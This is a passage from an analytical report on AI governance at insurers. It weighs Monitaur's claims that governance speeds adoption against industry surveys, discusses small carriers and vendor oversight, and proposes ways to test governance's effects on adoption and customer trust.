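But a record can be genuine and still show very little. Suppose a company's staff review 4,000 automated decisions a year and override three. The log may mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers approve whatever they see. To find out which, somebody else has to check a sample. If independent adjusters re-examined 200 of the decisions and found 16 wrong, the error rate would be 8%, and the reviewers probably missed about 300 mistakes. Imsirovic had this problem in mind when he asked whether a reviewer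 has enough information, time and authority to question a result.

Imsirovic said the answer he hears most consistently about governance is that a human is in the loop. Doug Ommen, Iowa's insurance commissioner, asked whether companies were putting this in writing. Imsirovic replied that he mostly heard about it in conversation and had not seen much documentation, though AM Best has no formal process for collecting it. Some insurers may therefore not have documented their governance.

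Regulators could answer both objections by asking insurers for less description of their models and more data on results. For a handful of models that decide claims or coverage, they could request error rates, waiting times and complaints, broken down by group where the data allow. They could drop most of Exhibit D for everything else. Insurers might resist this more than filling in forms, because the results could reveal wrongdoing. But regulators would get better evidence of how customers are affected for each hour of work, and an insurer that already tests its models would have most of the data ready.

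### Small insurers

Monitaur wrote in its August post that small mutual carriers, which are owned by their policyholders, face the same exhibit requirements as national carriers. The fifth draft partly supports this, since it has no exemption for small companies and no shorter version of the forms.

The same post describes the principle of proportionality, under which regulators focus on the systems that could do the most harm. The NAIC's draft applies this principle by letting a regulator stop after Exhibit A if a company's use of AI is limited or low in risk. A mutual that uses AI only to search its own documents might fill out one short form. So although a small insurer could face the questions Monitaur describes, Monitaur's statement is misleading about how many it is likely to face. The statement is also a sales message, since the post goes on to offer a readiness assessment.

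Still, proportionality in this sense depends on risk, not size. Imsirovic said governance should become stronger with higher stakes,
greater system autonomy, less explainability, faster change and more dependence by the insurer on a third party. A carrier with forty employees that buys an AI agent to pay claims would score high on most of these. It would need nearly the same controls as a national carrier with the same agent, but have far fewer people to run them.

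Some parts of the process also take a small insurer almost as much work as a large one. A mutual with two high-risk models would write 30 answers for Exhibit C, while a national carrier with 40 such models would write 600. But both would cover the same 16 topics in the Exhibit B checklist, and both need a written programme to support their answers. As in the earlier break-even example, a company that adds few AI systems may never save enough on later reviews to recover the cost of the programme.

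Imsirovic was most concerned about companies new to AI, which may introduce it without thinking it through. He said that companies that started earlier have had more time to develop their governance, and tend to have higher ratings and well-established risk management. A small carrier that has just bought its first claims model would fit his description of a new user, though new users aren't always small. His remark suggests that governance at the experienced companies grew alongside their use of AI, or after it, whereas Habayeb usually says governance makes that use possible.

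Dealing with vendors may be the hardest part of governance for a small carrier. The carrier has to explain in Exhibit C how a model was validated before launch, and if it bought the model, only the vendor may know. Imsirovic said the rights to test a vendor's system and be told about important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls a company sets up for itself. A national carrier can threaten to take a large contract elsewhere, but a small one usually can't.

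If one state examined a widely used vendor's model and shared its findings, dozens of small carriers could avoid asking that vendor the same questions. Each carrier would still have to check how the model performed on its own customers. Habayeb wrote in his spring post for Monitaur that it was still unclear whether regulators would evaluate vendors directly or had the capacity to do so.

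## Whether governed insurers adopt more AI and earn more trust

Habayeb's claim that more governance speeds up adoption rests mainly on two numbers. One comes from his remark about returns on AI, and the other from a case study in which a customer's AI projects grew eightfold in six months. Neither is strong evidence about adoption, and the independent surveys of 2025 and 2026 only partly support his claim.

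### Where Monitaur's numbers come from

In the interview for chief information officers, Habayeb said that companies with more advanced AI governance get two to three times better returns on their AI investment. Monitaur's written summary presents this as his own observation. It doesn't give a source, the number of companies, how he ranked their governance or what returns the others got. Monitaur repeated the figure as fact when it advertised the interview in its February 2026 newsletter.

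Habayeb may well have seen this pattern among companies he knows, but many insurers couldn't confirm it from their own financial records. Recamara (2026), in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers*, reported that Moody's had found that about two in three North American insurers and brokers used AI in their core business, while most kept no consistent record of what it earned them.

An insurer can also earn better returns on AI without adopting more of it. Suppose an insurer runs ten AI projects that cost $1 million each. Five bring in $3 million each and five bring in nothing, so the insurer gets back $15 million on the $10 million it spent, a return of 50%. If a governance team had stopped three of the failures at the start, the insurer would have run three fewer projects and got back the same $15 million on $7 million, a return of 114%.

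The eightfold figure comes from Monitaur's *How a Fortune 200 financial services company scaled AI projects*. The unnamed company hired Monitaur in 2024, published a governance policy in 32 days and had a method for rating risk in 46. Monitaur lists "8x growth in AI projects in 6 months" among the results, but the company's AI governance manager said it had managed to "8x AI model inventory".

At least part of the inventory's growth probably comes from finding AI the company already had, since it hired Monitaur partly to bring its models into one inventory. If it had listed 10 models and then found 70 more in other departments, it could report eightfold growth without launching anything. Monitaur doesn't give the starting count or the number of systems in use.

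Finding unlisted models is still valuable, because an insurer can't test a model it doesn't know about, but it isn't evidence of faster adoption. The same problem applies to Monitaur's report that a second customer's "AI project inventory" tripled in six months. In *Enterprise AI governance built for results*, Monitaur generalizes from one company to "regulated enterprises" and claims that they "grow governed AI projects 8x". The word "governed" makes the claim more accurate, since a project can become governed long after it starts.

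### Surveys of governance and adoption

Capgemini's *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2026* has the most detailed comparison of insurers. The consultancy, which sells AI services to insurers, interviewed 344 senior executives in 18 markets between December 2025 and March 2026. It found that 60% of insurers were still exploring AI or running trials, and that 42% did not track any measures of AI's success.

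Capgemini also scored insurers on their executives' own assessments and called about the top 10% "intelligence trailblazers". Their revenue grew 21% faster than that of other insurers between 2021 and 2024, and their share prices rose 51% more. Because Capgemini defined the group by rank, its size doesn't measure how many insurers have managed to scale AI.

The score includes the maturity of a company's AI governance as well as its stage of adoption and the benefits it reports, so Trailblazers will tend to have better governance by definition. The growth figures cover the years before the interviews, so some of these companies may have grown first and then spent the money on governance.

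Even with a score that favours governance, centralised governance does little to set the trailblazers apart:

| Practice | Trailblazers | Other insurers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and cloud systems integrated across the company | 86% | 35% | 51 |
| Ability to scale proven AI models across departments | 74% | 24% | 50 |
| Systematic tracking of AI experiments | 69% | 24% | 45 |
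| AI responsibilities in job descriptions | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| AI spending on change management beyond basic training | 43% | 11% | 32 |
| Training that runs from AI basics to specific roles | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Teams from several departments with shared targets | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| IT department builds shared data pipelines | 66% | 42% | 24 |
| Centralised AI governance | 66% | 50% | 16 |

If each executive represented a different insurer, only about 34 insurers were trailblazers. The margin of error on the last gap would then be about 17 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

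Centralisation is also a poor measure of what Habayeb recommends, because he said in the interview for chief information officers that governance can give individual business units more control. Clear ownership is closer to his argument, and Capgemini's figures on it support him more. Trailblazers were far more likely to write AI responsibilities into job descriptions, though this too counts towards the score. Of all insurers, 55% named unclear ownership of AI projects as a barrier, which is probably the best independent support for his argument in these surveys.

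NTT DATA's *2026 Global AI Report for Insurance* (2026) is less useful because it doesn't show whether insurance "AI leaders" are more likely than laggards to use centralised governance. The technology company found that 67.4% of leaders do, but it gives figures for laggards only on several other practices.

In September 2026 the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings seemed to agree with Habayeb. *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards* (Recamara, 2026) attributed the forecast in its title to the agency. S&P's survey of reinsurers, which insure other insurers, can't test that forecast. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026), 78% had an AI governance framework and the other 22% were developing one. S&P doesn't state how many companies answered, but the percentages would fit a sample as small as nine. Every company had included AI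 in its strategy or was doing so, and S&P didn't compare the results of those with and without a framework. The survey does support Habayeb's starting point about visibility, as all the respondents named a lack of transparency in AI decisions as a major risk.

Two other surveys suggest that governance and adoption often don't go together. Piasecki, Hopper and Manyem (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Appears to be Ready, But Most Insurers Are Not*, surveyed 152 carriers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on a carrier's behalf) for AM Best in November 2025. They found that 63% had formal AI policies, but only 41% said they were actively using AI in their core business, according to AM Best. At least 22% therefore had a policy without such use. About 20% considered themselves advanced, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026).

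Grant Thornton surveyed 100 insurance leaders in February and March 2026. Of these, 62% said they were scaling AI across several functions and 52% reported revenue growth from it, but only 24% were very confident that they could pass an independent review of their AI governance within 90 days. So at least 28% reported revenue growth without being very confident of passing. Grant Thornton, which sells governance services, warns that such growth will stall without better controls, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether it will.

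AI adoption also seems to be outpacing governance more widely. Nearly nine in ten organisations use AI in at least one business function, and most haven't built governance to match, according to Recamara (2026), in *AI governance isn't keeping pace with AI adoption, AXA XL warns*. Rosanes (2026), in *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*, reported a similar result in December from an exploratory study by MIT and the Society of Actuaries. Generative AI is straining actuaries' governance frameworks, which were built for deterministic models that always give the same output for the same input.

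If companies adopt AI this widely with weak governance, weak governance isn't stopping them, but it could still be limiting them to safer uses. Testing this would require a survey that compares well-governed and poorly governed insurers separately on their use of AI to summarize documents and to decide claims. AM Best could start by checking whether the 63% with formal policies use more AI than the rest.

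### Compliance as a cause of delay

Many insurers say compliance holds AI back. In Capgemini's survey, 61% named regulatory and compliance constraints as a barrier to scaling AI. In Grant Thornton's survey, 56% named regulatory or compliance uncertainty as a top barrier, and 44% said governance or compliance problems had contributed to an AI project failing or underperforming.

Grant Thornton treats the 44% as a reason for more governance, but someone who thinks governance is a burden could cite it just as easily. An executive whose project failed because nobody had decided who owned it could give the same answer as one whose project failed because a committee took five months to approve it.

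The 56% is a different problem for Habayeb, because an insurer can't tell from its own records what the law will be. In an article in Monitaur's February newsletter, attorney Karin Aldama said an executive order proposing unified federal governance of AI laws would leave insurers uncertain until the government had fully implemented it. Good records might still make an insurer readier for several possible rules.

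Monitaur itself accepts that governance can slow AI down. On its home page, it asks visitors, "Is your AI governance framework creating a bottleneck?" The question fits Habayeb's view that some forms of governance don't work. It is also a good way to sell software to companies that already have a governance programme.

Insurers report larger obstacles than compliance. In Capgemini's survey, more insurers named old IT systems (81%) and poor or inaccessible data (74%). AM Best's respondents named data readiness, security and privacy, and integration with old systems. Datos Insights (2026) found that 42% of insurers considered data quality the top barrier to scaling AI, and that the share reporting integration problems had risen from 16% to 31% in a year. Governance might help with data, since it requires someone to record where the data comes from, but it can do little about old claims systems.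 If these surveys are right, even excellent governance would speed up AI adoption only modestly at most insurers.

One of Grant Thornton's clients, a mutual insurer, used generative AI to summarise customers' calls without first checking whether the summaries were accurate or exposed personal information. Skipping the checks probably got the tool into use sooner, but an audit later found inconsistent summaries, weak human review and undocumented handling of data, problems the insurer could fix before they caused trouble with regulators or customers. Measured only by the number of systems launched, this insurer did better than one that spent two months testing first.

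### Why governed insurers might have more AI anyway

If a good survey found that insurers with strong governance use more AI, governance might be the cause, but well-run companies may also be better at both governing AI and adopting it.

A hypothetical market of 100 insurers illustrates the problem. Forty are well funded and run 20 AI systems each, and the other sixty run 5 each. Governance has no effect on these numbers. But the well-funded companies are more likely to pay for it, so 30 of the forty have strong governance, compared with 15 of the sixty. The 45 strongly governed insurers then average

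(30 × 20 + 15 × 5) ÷ 45 = 15 systems,

while the other 55 average

(10 × 20 + 45 × 5) ÷ 55 ≈ 7.7 systems.

A survey would find that insurers with strong AI governance had nearly twice as much AI, even though governance had caused none of the difference. Habayeb's figure of two to three times better returns could arise the same way.

Companies probably do differ like this. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 cases of companies using AI and found very different outcomes from the same technology and the same uses. They attributed the differences to the organisation, including its processes, leadership and willingness to change, and never to the AI model. Habayeb could fairly count governance among those processes. But a company with good leadership will probably also have better data, better engineers and more patience, and researchers who survey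 companies only about governance will credit it with the effects of all these advantages.

Adopting more AI can also lead companies to govern it. Monitaur's home page describes companies that consider buying or building governance software once their AI programmes have "grown past the point where informal oversight proves sufficient". It also describes an insurer that uses Monitaur to govern a growing number of vendors' AI projects as demand for them rises inside the company. In both descriptions AI came before governance, as it may have at the experienced companies Imsirovic described.

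Habayeb's explanation could still be right. An insurer might adopt some AI, find that it needs governance, and then adopt more because governance has made the next project easier. A single survey can't distinguish that sequence from other possible sequences, because it records how much governance and AI a company has but not which came first.

### What customers know and accept

An insurer can govern its AI well without its customers knowing. The Model Bulletin expects insurers to tell customers that AI is in use, but customers can't learn from that notice whether anyone tested the model or who is responsible for it. The claim that governance earns customers' trust therefore needs separate evidence.

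Customers do seem to be warming to AI. Insurance Business' *Few insurers successfully scale AI, report finds* cites a survey by Insurity, an insurance software company, in which support for AI among property and casualty policyholders rose from 20% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Governance is unlikely to explain such a fast change, since customers can't see most governance work. Support probably rose because people have become used to AI in the rest of their lives.

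Capgemini polled 1,113 people in 18 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 51% of customers were very comfortable with insurers using AI for proactive services. Respondents wanted services such as personalised advice and alerts that help prevent losses. Someone who welcomes a storm warning from an AI system may feel differently about AI rejecting their claim. Both surveys are about AI in general, so they don't show whether customers who know how an insurer governs its AI accept more of its decisions.

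It is also unclear whether customers are holding insurers back from adopting AI. In Grant Thornton's survey, 38% of insurance leaders called customers the biggest external pressure on them to adopt AI, 12 points above the average across industries. If customers are already pushing for AI, reassuring them about it won't lead insurers to adopt much more. But the survey reports executives' impressions, and customers who want their claims paid faster may not care whether insurers use AI to do it.

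An insurer could test the effect of governance on trust fairly cheaply by randomly sending one of three letters to customers whose claims a model had helped to decide. The first would mention only that the company used AI. The second would add that an independent team had tested the model and that a named manager was accountable for it. The third would instead give the main reasons for the decision and a phone number for a person who could change it. The insurer would then compare appeals, complaints and renewals, separately for customers who got their money and those who didn't.

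The Apple Card case suggests that the third letter would do better than the second, because customers there wanted an explanation of their own credit limits. But the second letter's sentence about independent testing might reassure customers even if the testing was poor, and they would then be less likely to appeal against wrong decisions. The insurer should therefore try that letter only with a model whose error rate outsiders have checked.

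### A study that would test the claim

The best test of Habayeb's claim would be to introduce the same governance programme in different business units at different times. Several insurers could pool, say, 30 units and randomly choose ten to start each year. Because the order is random, the units that start early shouldn't be systematically richer or better run than those that start late. The units still waiting would show what happens without the programme.

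Suppose the first ten units took a median of 10 months to get a system from proposal to live use, and after a year with the programme they take 6. The waiting units also started at 10 months and now take 8, because AI tools have improved for everyone. The programme's effect is then the difference between the two improvements:

(10 − 6) − (10 − 8) = 2 months saved.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited governance with all four months.

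The researchers would have to search every unit for existing AI before the programme began, or they would count old systems as new ones, which was the problem with the eightfold figure. They should measure the time to launch from the date of each proposal, and include proposals that never launch. Otherwise a programme that rejected every difficult project would look fast, because only the easy ones would be counted. They should also record how many claims or policies each system handles, since ten little-used chatbots matter less than one model that handles payment for half the company's claims.

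Failures are the hardest to compare because a governed unit monitors its models, so it will find more mistakes than a unit that doesn't, and may seem worse. An outside team should check a random sample of decisions in every unit, including units still waiting for governance. The study also needs to run for at least two or three years to cover the later systems, where a programme is meant to save time.

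Researchers could run a cheaper but weaker test by comparing states, which adopted the Model Bulletin at different times, with some still not having adopted it by May 2026. They could compare small carriers that sell in only one state, before and after that state adopted the bulletin, with similar carriers in states that hadn't. They couldn't learn much from national carriers, which need a programme wherever they are based. States that adopt early may differ in other ways, so researchers would need to check that AI use in the two groups was growing at the same rate beforehand. Some carriers will also respond to a bulletin with paperwork alone, so this design would measure the effect of requiring governance. Only the first design could directly test Habayeb's claim, which is about doing governance well.
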